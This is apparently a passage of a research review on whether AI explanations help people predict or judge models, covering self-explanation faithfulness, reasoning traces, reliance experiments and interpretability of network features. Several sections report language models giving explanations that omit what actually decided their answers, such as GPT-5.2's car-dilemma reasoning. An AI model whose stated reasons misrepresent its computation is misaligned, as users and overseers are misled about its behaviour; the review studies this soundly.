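The researchers therefore varied the explanations according to how much people trusted the assistant. When trust was 4 or below, the assistant gave reasons for its answer, which reduced underreliance at those moments by 13% to 31%, depending on the task. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong, which reduced overreliance by 10% to 23%. Explanations that appeared every time were less useful, and constant supporting reasons lowered the doctors' accuracy. Making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance when trust was high, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from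 slowing people down.

These results are promising, but each group had only 20 or 30 people. The researchers calculated the effects from moments of low or high trust, and the explanations may have changed who reached those moments. When participants saw supporting reasons, they also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so some of that benefit may have come from the wait.

The method is also hard to use outside a laboratory. The assistant has to ask for a trust rating after every answer, because Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate trust well enough from people's behaviour. Participants also adjusted their trust after learning the right answer each time, which a doctor may not find out for weeks, if at all. A company could also use the method to give reassuring reasons to anyone who starts to doubt its product, even when the doubt is justified.

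## Do a language model's own explanations help people predict it?

Researchers or separate programs produced most of the explanations described so far. A language model can also explain its own answer in the same conversation, with almost no extra work, and many users may never read any other kind of explanation. These explanations resemble the prose that GPT-4 wrote about another model's scores, but there is no table of scores to check them against.

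### Why the explanation may not match the computation

A language model generates text one word or part of a word at a time, calculating each from all the text before it. If it answers first and explains afterwards, the explanation cannot have influenced the answer, and the model may be giving the kind of reason that people usually give for such an answer. If it writes out its reasoning first, which researchers call chain of thought, the reasoning can affect the answer but may leave out other influences on it.

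Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning, and plausible if it convinces people. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out that models' own explanations are plausible, but that it is unclear whether they are faithful. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested faithfulness by giving models misleading cues. For instance, they showed a model sample questions in which the first option was always right. The model then tended to choose the first option in new questions, but its explanations didn't mention the pattern.

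Such cues rarely change newer models' answers, so the test now reveals little about them. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) used consistency checks instead. For example, a model might list the words in a review that it says determined its verdict. The experimenters would then delete those words and ask again. If the verdict stays the same, those words were probably not decisive. The results depended heavily on the model and the task, so a good result on film reviews is no reason to trust the same model's explanations of medical advice. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice, so a single mismatch may be due to chance.

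Even a faithful explanation can be too complicated to use. A user who wants to know what the model will do next needs an explanation that leads to correct predictions.

### Predicting related answers

*Do Models Explain Themselves?*, the 2023 study that scored precision and generality separately, calls this property counterfactual simulatability. The test has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
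2. A language model writes related questions that the explanation seems to cover.
3. A reader works out from the explanation how the first model would answer each related question, or decides that the explanation doesn't settle it.
4. The first model answers the related questions, and the experimenters compare its answers with the reader's predictions.

Two scores follow:

precision = predictions that match the model's answers ÷ all predictions made

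generality = 1 − average similarity between the questions that the reader could predict

Suppose a model answers yes to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. The table shows four related questions, with invented answers.

| Related question | Reader's prediction | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can swans fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Can a robin cross a river? | Yes | Yes |
| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No |
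| Can bats fly? | Can't tell | Not counted |

Two of the three predictions match, so precision is 67%. One way to measure similarity is the share of words that two questions have in common, ignoring words such as "can" and "a". The questions about swans and penguins use three different words in total and share one, "fly", so their similarity is a third. The question about the robin shares no words with either. The average similarity over the three pairs is 0.11, so generality is 1 − 0.11 = 0.89.

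If the explanation had been "all eagles can fly", the reader might have been able to predict only the answers about bald eagles and golden eagles. Both predictions would have been right, so precision would have been 100%. But generality would have been only 0.5, because "Can bald eagles fly?" and "Can golden eagles fly?" share two of their four words. The broader explanation lets the reader predict answers to more questions, but some of those predictions are wrong.

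The 2023 results are dated because they come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On yes/no questions that require several facts, the explanations' precision was between 77% and 84%. Precision had almost no correlation with generality or with how plausible people found the explanations. Explanations written before the answer were not clearly more precise than those written after it.

An explanation could also mislead readers even when everything in it was true. GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite.

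Nobody in the study made predictions without an explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed to the precision of about 80%. A reader who already knew that few Moroccans eat pork could have predicted an answer about pork belly without the explanation.

### From yes/no answers to longer texts

Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary or a piece of advice, so Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, asked whether readers could predict some of its contents. They used a language model to split each explanation into separate points. If a model explains that a news summary should include the key event and any important quotations, a reader can expect both in the model's summary of another article. Precision is the share of expected points that appear in the new text.

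Student annotators checked texts that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for two tasks. For news summaries, precision was 0.81 when the model explained first and 0.89 when it explained afterwards. For answers to medical questions, precision was 0.51 and 0.59, respectively. The medical explanations were also less general, scoring 0.20 to 0.26, compared with about 0.5 for the explanations of summaries.

One likely reason is that a small change to the question can matter more in medicine. If someone has chest pain during exercise, a model might suggest warming up properly. If the person adds that they have started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking it. A reader could not have predicted that advice from the first explanation.

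The difference could come partly from the measurement, though. The annotators judged that GPT-4 Turbo had split 96% of the news explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. This study also had no condition without explanations, and most people would expect a news summary to include the key event anyway. So the explanations may have contributed little to the high score for summaries.

### Machines gain more than people

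Two studies from 2026 added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4 would answer yes/no questions. The volunteers saw one question with GPT-4's answer, predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of the answer they were shown.

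| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Out of 700 predictions about GPT-4, people got roughly 15 more right than before, a gain that could easily be due to chance. But their confidence rose by more than a point on a five-point scale, and they felt they understood the model much better.

The effect of explanations varied with the kind of question. When the related question added some background facts, explanations raised people's accuracy from 76% to 82%. When it reversed an assumption in the earlier question, accuracy was 36% without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing. When another language model had written the related questions, explanations changed accuracy by between -2 and +1 percentage points.

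The volunteers also wrote down their reasons. Explanations helped when they gave a criterion that applied directly to the new question. For example, one volunteer read an explanation that mentioned programmes that give free school lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to predict an answer about how many pupils are guaranteed a lunch. In other cases, a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would class police work as dangerous.

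Language models that did the same task gained far more from the explanations than the volunteers did, about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. These averages cover explanations from three models, while the volunteers saw only GPT-4's. The predicting models could also decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often once they had an explanation. On the questions that people also answered, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so a model's gain is a poor estimate of a person's.

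In the 2023 study, by contrast, GPT-4 agreed with human readers about as well as the readers agreed with one another. Those readers had passed an exam and were told to judge only what followed logically from the explanation. Hong and Roth's volunteers could predict however they liked, which is closer to what users do.

### Better evidence from newer models

The other study, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), used only language models to read the explanations, but it tested much newer models. There were 18, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, a model judged from a short record whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its judgement. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. Other tasks used records on topics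 such as diabetes, income and employees who might leave their jobs.

Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Because accuracy was often high to begin with, Mayne and colleagues also calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

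If predictors score 80% without an explanation and 86% with one, they gain 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37% on this measure. The smallest models tended to give the least useful explanations, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

These averages include some bad failures. For 5% to 15% of the predictions, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car run over four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, and explained that when the numbers are equal it follows the principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and the women, it steered the car into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar. GPT-5.2's explanation didn't mention whether the people were men or women, which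 seems to have decided its choice, so anyone who believed the explanation would have predicted the second answer wrongly.

Explanations were most useful for diabetes, with a normalised gain of 43%, and least useful for moral dilemmas like this, with 6%. Yet moral dilemmas may be where people most want to understand a model. In the income records, predictors were most likely to be misled when a person's education or occupation had changed, and failures in general didn't usually involve sex or race. This suggests that explanations often describe poorly how the models use relevant facts.

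Some prediction errors are unavoidable because the models answer inconsistently. Even a predictor that knew the most likely answer to every question would reach a normalised gain of only 78% for Qwen3-32B, one of the models. The gain with explanations was 36%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

### Does the model know something about itself?

Any sensible text about heart disease might help a reader predict what a model will say about it. To test whether a model's own explanations are more helpful than that, Mayne and colleagues replaced them with explanations by other models that had given the same answer. The original explanations were more useful for all five families of models, by between 1.7 and 4.3 points of normalised gain.

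The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves that an outsider can't get from their answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* calls it unlikely that such explanations reflect real introspection. The result fits a modest version of either view. A model that strongly associates heart disease with age will tend both to mention age in its explanations and to rely on it in its next answer. Its explanation would then be a better guide to that answer than another model's, even if the model never examined its own computation.

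Explanations by other models improved predictions about nine tenths as much as the model's own explanations did, so most of the benefit came from information about the subject.

Hong and Roth (2026) later reached a similar result with Wikipedia passages in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They had GPT-5-mini predict how three small language models would answer a second question about a passage, given each model's answer to the first. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions.

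| Explanation of the first answer | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18 to 24 |
| The most influential sentence in the passage, according to a feature attribution | 10 to 17 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The attribution's evidence, rewritten as fluent prose | About 2 |
| The most influential word or phrase | −1 to 1 |

Fluent rewriting removed most of the evidence's value, so a designer who polishes an explanation may make it less useful. Step-by-step reasoning also had a larger advantage than in the earlier studies, where it did no better than explanations written afterwards.

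But much of this gain may have little to do with understanding the model. GPT-5-mini also predicted a model's answers much more accurately after reading a different model's reasoning. Llama 3's reasoning, for example, raised accuracy by 24 points on Llama 3's own answers and by an average of 18 points on the other two models' answers. In one case, the reasoning stated that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, so GPT-5-mini could predict that the model would give no answer. This prediction relied on information about the passage, and any careful reader of the passage would have made it too.

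### Reasoning on the screen

Many current models generate a long text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic usually show users a summary instead of the whole trace. Users mostly read these texts to decide whether to believe the answer, which is a different task from predicting what the model will do.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how well five explanation formats help people decide whether a model's answer is right. They recruited 125 people who had finished secondary school and gave them problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation, but most could not solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four of which were wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct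 judgement.

One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, arguments that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. The table's last column gives the gap between the two rates, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

| Format | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
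|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and about as many wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance of right and wrong answers was as large as for people who saw the arguments for and against. The summary also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Only the one-sided arguments made people accept more wrong answers. These results don't support the paper's conclusions that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces persuade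 people to accept answers whether or not they are right.

All of these differences are uncertain. Each percentage rests on about 100 judgements by 25 people, so chance alone could shift it by about 10 points in either direction, and the main results include no significance tests. Overreliance was lowest among people given the arguments for and against, but they still accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers, and the drop from 54.2% could easily be due to chance.

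Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the one-sided arguments helpful in 83% of cases, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written them after R1 had answered. The full trace was the only one of these texts that R1 had produced itself, and participants found it helpful least often, in 56.5% of cases.

A trace that people find unhelpful may still be useful to them. When participants rated a trace as helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgements were correct, because most of those answers were wrong. Perhaps R1's traces were harder to follow on problems that were difficult for it. If so, tidying up the text removes a sign that the answer may be wrong,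 which would fit the smaller gap with summaries.

### When people know something the model doesn't

Participants in the exam study had little knowledge with which to judge the answer. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) gave people information that the language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, lacked. The 752 participants acted as hiring managers and predicted whether candidates would be hired, based on ratings from 1 to 5. They first predicted on their own, then saw the model's recommendation and predicted again.

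In the first 20 rounds, people and the model both had ratings for education and experience. In the next 20, people also had a rating for personality fit, the most important of the three, and the experimenters told them that the model didn't have it. One group saw none of the model's reasoning, another saw a brief version, and a third saw an extensive version with three lines of reasoning that led to the same recommendation.

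| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the model, when people knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

People sensibly followed the model less once they knew more than it did. But those who saw its reasoning followed it about 4 percentage points more often than those who didn't (p < .001 for both versions). The reasoning could not have covered personality fit, so it gave people no grounds for disregarding the personality-fit rating.

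Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller gains in the last row to people neglecting what they knew. But the gain is the difference in accuracy between the two halves of the experiment, and the researchers report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when following the model was a good idea. A higher starting point leaves a smaller gain even if people end up equally accurate. The rise in agreement is therefore firmer evidence than the loss of accuracy.

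The brief and extensive versions had about the same effect, which seems to conflict with another study. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) reports that people overestimated language models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations, and that longer explanations increased people's confidence in the answers without making the answers more accurate. But that study measured confidence, while the hiring experiment measured how often people agreed with the model, and a longer explanation may only make people surer of an answer they had already decided to accept. The participants in the hiring experiment also knew the two ratings that the model had used, so they had less reason to judge it by how much it wrote.

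### Errors inside the reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* planted errors in models' reasoning about moral situations shown in pictures, to test whether the errors would make people doubt the models' answers. It measured trust and behaviour separately. People who agreed with a model's conclusion often kept relying on the model despite its flawed reasoning. A confident tone also made people less likely to detect the errors.

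Judging an explanation by whether its conclusion seems right is a reasonable shortcut when people know the answer, since a right answer is useful even if the reasons for it are bad. But it works poorly for learning how a model behaves, because people who ignore bad reasons miss a sign that the model may get a similar case wrong.

People may also be unable to tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues (2024), in which people who saw only one kind of explanation trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as answers with faithful ones. This is to be expected, because a reader who sees a single explanation has nothing to compare it with, as in the car dilemma, where the first answer looks principled until the reader sees the second.

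### Giving people a reason to doubt

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) studied which parts of a model's answer affect reliance when people ask general knowledge questions. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

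Sources help much as the lines in the maze experiments did, by giving people something to check. Inconsistencies let a reader tell that something is wrong without knowing the subject, because two contradictory statements can't both be true. A designer could therefore leave any contradictions in an explanation visible. Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so an interface could also submit it several times and show users where the answers disagree. Agreement would be weak evidence that an answer is right, since a model can repeat the same mistake.

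Explanations can also be worded to warn people that an answer may be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues changed explanations to express more doubt when the model assigned its answer a lower probability. People then became better at estimating the model's accuracy and at telling right answers from wrong ones. This depends on the model's probabilities being informative. If a model assigns a high probability to a false answer, wording that reflects that probability will make people more confident in the answer.

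## Can people tell what a network's internal features stand for?

A language model's explanation of its own answer can leave out what determined that answer. The model's internal features are more direct evidence, because a program can measure exactly how active each one is on any input. But people can't tell what a feature stands for from an activation value such as 4.7, so someone has to explain the feature before anyone can use it.

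The simplest explanation of a feature is a set of the inputs that activate it most, such as nine photographs of dogs' faces. A label is a more general explanation, a phrase such as "units of measurement" that a language model usually writes after reading the strongest examples.

For networks that process images, a program can also make a synthetic image by starting with random noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to make the feature more active. Supporters hoped that this single picture, like a good general explanation, would show only what causes the activation. Photographs may not show whether a feature responds to a dog's eyes or to the rest of its face, because the two nearly always appear together.

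### Photographs against synthetic images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how much synthetic images help people predict what activates a unit. They studied the network's own units rather than features from a sparse autoencoder. In the main task, participants saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

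A year later, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a task that should have suited synthetic images better. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and chose the copy that would activate the unit more. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time in either task.

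| Task | No examples | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs (10 people) | Close to 50% | 92% | 82% |
| The same task, second experiment (23 people) | – | 91% | 72% |
| The same task with one strong example and no weak ones | – | 73% | 64% |
| Choose between two covered copies (50 people per group) | 60% | About 67% | About 67% |

In the first task, people were also faster and more confident with photographs. Experts did no better than people with little knowledge of such networks (p = .44). The photographs' resemblance to the test pictures was a fair advantage, since people usually want to know how a network handles real pictures.

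In the second task, neither kind of example helped much. People without examples could reach 60%, perhaps by assuming that the unit responded to the main object and choosing the copy that left it visible. Nine examples added only about 7 percentage points. So people could often recognise another picture that a unit would respond to without knowing which part of the picture caused the response.

### Less extreme pictures

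Both tasks used test photographs from the extremes of the unit's range, which makes the right answer as clear as possible. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the first task with 767 units from nine networks and more than 1,900 participants. With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Larger and newer networks were no easier to understand than one almost a decade old.

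The researchers then made the task harder for two of the networks by choosing less extreme test photographs, starting with the 99th percentile of activation. A photograph at that level still activates the unit more than 99% of the collection does, but in a collection of a million, 10,000 photographs activate it even more, and the nine that people study come from the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply when the examples were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic images.

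This test would be unfair if the unit responded to one thing at the top of its range and something else lower down. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because the activations taper off smoothly with no separate peak. But what a unit responds to can change even when its activations taper smoothly. For example, a unit could respond most to dogs' faces and somewhat less to any brown fur, with no gap in activation between the two. An explanation made up of nine dogs' faces would then be misleading.

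The two-choice task also lets people succeed by elimination. If one of the new photographs resembles the weak examples, they can rule it out without knowing what the unit responds to. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues checked this by replacing the strong examples with pictures from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Chance was 50%, but people scored 53% for one network and 60% for another. In the 2023 experiment, people had scored higher for the second network (83% against 80%), but that was only 23 points above its baseline with the mid-range pictures, compared with 27 for the first.

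### Finding a feature in a new picture

Colin and colleagues therefore asked participants to locate a feature in a photograph instead of choosing between options. Participants saw a synthetic image for the feature, the nine photographs that activated it most strongly, and a heat map of where it was active in each. They then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected it to be active. In a second task, they described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders because a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things.

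The score for a click depends on p, the share of the picture that is less active than the clicked spot, and m, the same share for a spot of average activation:

score = 0.5 × p ÷ m, if p is below m

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) ÷ (1 − m), otherwise

If m is 0.7, for instance, a click on a spot more active than 91% of the picture scores 0.85. By Colin and colleagues' formula, random clicks score 0.75 − 0.5 × m on average, or 0.40 in this example. They state that the average is 0.5, but this is true only when m is 0.5. When a feature is active in one small area, m is high and random clicks score lower on average.

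The experiment compared two supervised models, which learned from labelled pictures, with four foundation models, which developers train on broad data for many uses. The analysis covers 377 people across both tasks. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a short 2026 conference paper by Colin, Oliver and Serre, gives the number of people in the clicking task as 228 and also reports each model's accuracy at classifying pictures.

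| Model | Kind | Locating score | Naming score | Confidence in the description, out of 5 | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86 | 0.273 | 3.61 | 78.9% |
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 | 78.2% |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 80 | 0.260 | 3.41 | 83.9% |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 | 78.2% |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 | 80% |
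| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71 | 0.259 | 3.68 | 84% |

(Locating scores are out of 100. The naming score measures how well a description matches the parts of the pictures where the feature is most active, and unrelated descriptions average 0.19.)

Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than supervised ones. The supervised models score higher, but ViT-S leads DINOv3 and CLIP by less than a point in the locating task. The clearer results are the high score of ViT-B and the low scores of DINOv2 and SigLIP. With only two supervised models, it is hard to tell whether supervision is the reason. The test may also favour supervised models, because the researchers chose features that mattered for classifying pictures, the sort of task those models train on.

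Models whose features were active in smaller areas tended to score higher in both tasks, with correlations of 0.91 for locating and 0.99 for naming, though across only six models. A small area gives people something definite to look for. If a feature is active across half of each of nine street scenes, they have to guess what those halves have in common. This also means the scoring error probably disadvantages the supervised models, so correcting it could widen their lead.

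People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, although that model ranked last for locating features and second to last for naming them. As with the other kinds of explanation, people's feeling that they had understood a feature was a poor guide to whether they had.

The locating task did not test whether participants could tell if a feature was present at all, which a user would need to do. Every test photograph came from a case in which the feature mattered to the model's answer, so participants knew it was somewhere in the picture.

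### Labels that fit the strongest examples

A label that fits the examples that activate a feature most strongly may still describe the feature badly. Suppose a feature is active on 100 of 10,000 pictures, and the ten that activate it most strongly all show Dalmatians. It is also active, less strongly, on spotted cows, dice and spotted dresses. This table compares three labels for this invented feature.

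| Label | Strongest ten that it fits | Active pictures that it covers | Pictures it covers that activate the feature | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatians | 10 | 40 of 100 | 40 of 40 | 0.63 |
| Animals | 10 | 70 of 100 | 70 of 2,000 | 0.13 |
| Things with spots | 10 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 110 | 0.95 |

The correlation is between whether the label applies to a picture and whether the feature is active, across all 10,000 pictures. All three labels fit the ten pictures that activate the feature most strongly, so someone who checked only those would not see that "Dalmatians" is too narrow and "animals" far too broad.

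Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, note that most earlier human evaluations had this flaw because raters judged labels only against the examples that activated the neuron most strongly. They instead measure the correlation between whether the label applies to a picture and how strongly the neuron activates, rather than just whether it activates. This is expensive because people have to judge every picture. With three raters per picture, they estimate that evaluating a single label would cost about $600.

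A small random sample doesn't solve this, because in the example, more than half of such samples of 50 pictures would contain nothing with spots. The researchers' program is therefore more likely to pick pictures that strongly activate the feature and that an image model rates as likely to fit the label. It then corrects for this by giving less weight to the pictures it was more likely to pick.

Raters also make mistakes, about 13% of the time in a trial on a crowdsourcing site, which makes the check unreliable for rare labels. A person who rated all 10,000 pictures would correctly find spots in about 96 and wrongly find them in nearly 1,300. The researchers combine several ratings with a starting estimate of how likely the label is to apply. If that estimate is 1%, two "yes" ratings out of three raise it to only about 6% and three out of three raise it to 75%, whereas a majority vote would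 treat the label as certain in both cases.

In the final version of *Beyond Top Activations*, the sampling cuts the number of pictures by a factor of about 13 and the new way of combining ratings cuts the number of ratings by a factor of about 3, so a check costs about a fortieth as much. The 2025 version compared labelling methods for two vision models. The best labels overall were weighted sums such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", which did better than recent labels written by language models.

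This method measures whether a label is accurate but not whether a reader can use it, because raters see the label and a picture and never predict what the feature will do. A weighted sum may match the feature best but be harder to apply than a phrase, since people who classified wines and mushrooms from weights sometimes ignored the exact numbers.

### Features that miss what they should cover

Even a label that describes all of a feature's examples can promise too much. Examples show when the feature is active, but not when it fails to be. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure this failure in language models. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 short texts that activate a feature, with no label, and ask for ten similar ones. For a feature about watermelons, the new texts might mention a sorbet recipe and an eating contest. Sensitivity is then:

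sensitivity = new texts that activate the feature ÷ all new texts

In one large sparse autoencoder, 1,347 features scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on a standard automatic test of interpretability. About 6% of these (82) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less, though Tian and colleagues describe the 82 as "many". The analysis excluded most of the original sample, keeping only fairly common features that stay active when the text around them is cut short, so the figure may not hold for the excluded features.

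To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, people judged 102 texts without knowing where each came from. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, and did the same for 83% of further real examples. They recognised every text about an unrelated feature as weakly related or unrelated. At least one of the researchers was among the judges, but the blinding makes bias unlikely. The failures therefore seem to come from the features rather than from poor imitations.

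One known cause is that a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a mathematics feature may stay inactive on a text about algebra because a separate algebra feature is active. Larger sparse autoencoders have more such features, and their average sensitivity was lower, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000.

Low sensitivity matters most when someone assumes that a concept is absent because its feature is inactive. If a feature labelled "harmful requests" has a sensitivity of 0.5, it will fail to activate on about half of the requests that resemble its examples. A person who has seen only those examples, all of them harmful, has no reason to suspect that the feature misses so many others.

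### Can a language model stand in for people?

Sparse autoencoders can have a million features, too many for people to check. In the usual automatic test, one language model writes a label for a feature and another uses the label to predict when the feature is active. A low score can mean that the feature responds to unrelated things or that the label is bad. Tian and colleagues read the examples themselves for features with high sensitivity but low automatic scores, and found that most of these features looked clear.

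*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests features without giving the judge a label. The judge reads five short texts, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model and averaged 65%. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven.

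Accuracy was 78% on the texts that activated a feature most, so a test using only those texts would have made the features look clearer than they are. People still did far better than chance on the weakest activations, so even these often carry some meaning.

Paulo and Belrose then gave the same test to language models. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the human scores, although it tended to find features less clear than people did. A method that needs much less compute, using a small model to measure how similar the texts are, had a correlation of only 0.48. This method is not very sensitive to the particular word that activates the feature. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest language model in the comparison, found the odd one out only 27% of the time.

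A good language model can therefore sort clear features from unclear ones roughly as these two people would. They may not be typical, since both study sparse autoencoders professionally, though expertise made no difference in Borowski and colleagues' experiment with pictures. Spotting the odd one out is also easier than saying what the other four have in common, so people can succeed with only a vague idea of the feature, as they can in the two-choice task.

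### What people make of varied examples

If the strongest examples are too alike, one remedy is to show more varied ones. Varied examples can help people find a general principle, but only if they treat the variety as a clue. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) tested whether people do this when the examples explain an AI.

In the experiment, 33 people rated a simulated AI that judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger. For each of 60 scenes, it gave its verdict and five snippets from other pictures, which supposedly showed what it had seen in the scene. Müller made all of the snippets by hand. For a scene of someone walking on the tracks, they could show any of the following:

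| Snippets | What they showed | Average rating of the AI, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Varied | People doing different things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong position | People walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes | 31.9 |

Müller had expected the varied snippets to do as well as the precise ones, because they suggest that the AI has learned what makes the scene dangerous, which is that a person is on the tracks, whatever they are doing there. But people rated the AI lower for the varied snippets than for the precise ones, and no higher than when it seemed to mistake walking for standing. They readily rated it lower for ignoring the tracks, so they did notice errors that mattered.

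One explanation is that people overlooked the actions. They wrote a short label for each set of snippets. These labels mentioned an action 56% of the time for precise snippets, but only 37% for varied snippets and 35% for snippets with a wrong action. The 35% is odd because snippets with a wrong action all show the same action, so a label for what they share should include it. People may have described what the snippets had in common with the scene, not with one another.

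Another explanation is that people thought the AI's job was to find matching pictures. When they mentioned variety among the snippets, they nearly always treated it as a fault. This was a reasonable reading of the task, since the instructions gave examples of snippets that matched more or less precisely and never said that an AI should generalise. The ratings also measure only what people thought of the AI. Those who disliked the varied snippets might still have been better at predicting its verdict on a new scene, such as someone lying on the tracks.

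Müller suggests adding a phrase such as "being on tracks" to the snippets, to show people that the variety is intended. Combining a concrete explanation with a general one in this way could also help with internal features. A display could pair the label with examples from the whole range of activation and with some inputs that fit the label but leave the feature inactive. Borowski and colleagues' results give some support for including these inputs, since people did better when they also saw pictures that activated a unit weakly.

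## Do interfaces that show a network's internals help their users?

Someone who wonders whether a chatbot is flattering them is unlikely to search through a million internal features. Several research teams have therefore built interfaces that show a few measurements from inside a network in a simple display. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, distinguish three things that such interfaces let people do: inspect the network's internal activity, steer the network by pushing that activity in some direction, or edit particular parts of it. They found that most existing interfaces serve experts who audit models and few serve the general public.

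### A chatbot's guesses about its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, describe TalkTuner, which shows a chatbot's guesses about its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The chatbot, LLaMa2Chat-13B, does not store these guesses in any labelled place, so the researchers trained probes to find them. A probe is a simple formula that estimates from a network's internal activity whether something is true of the input:

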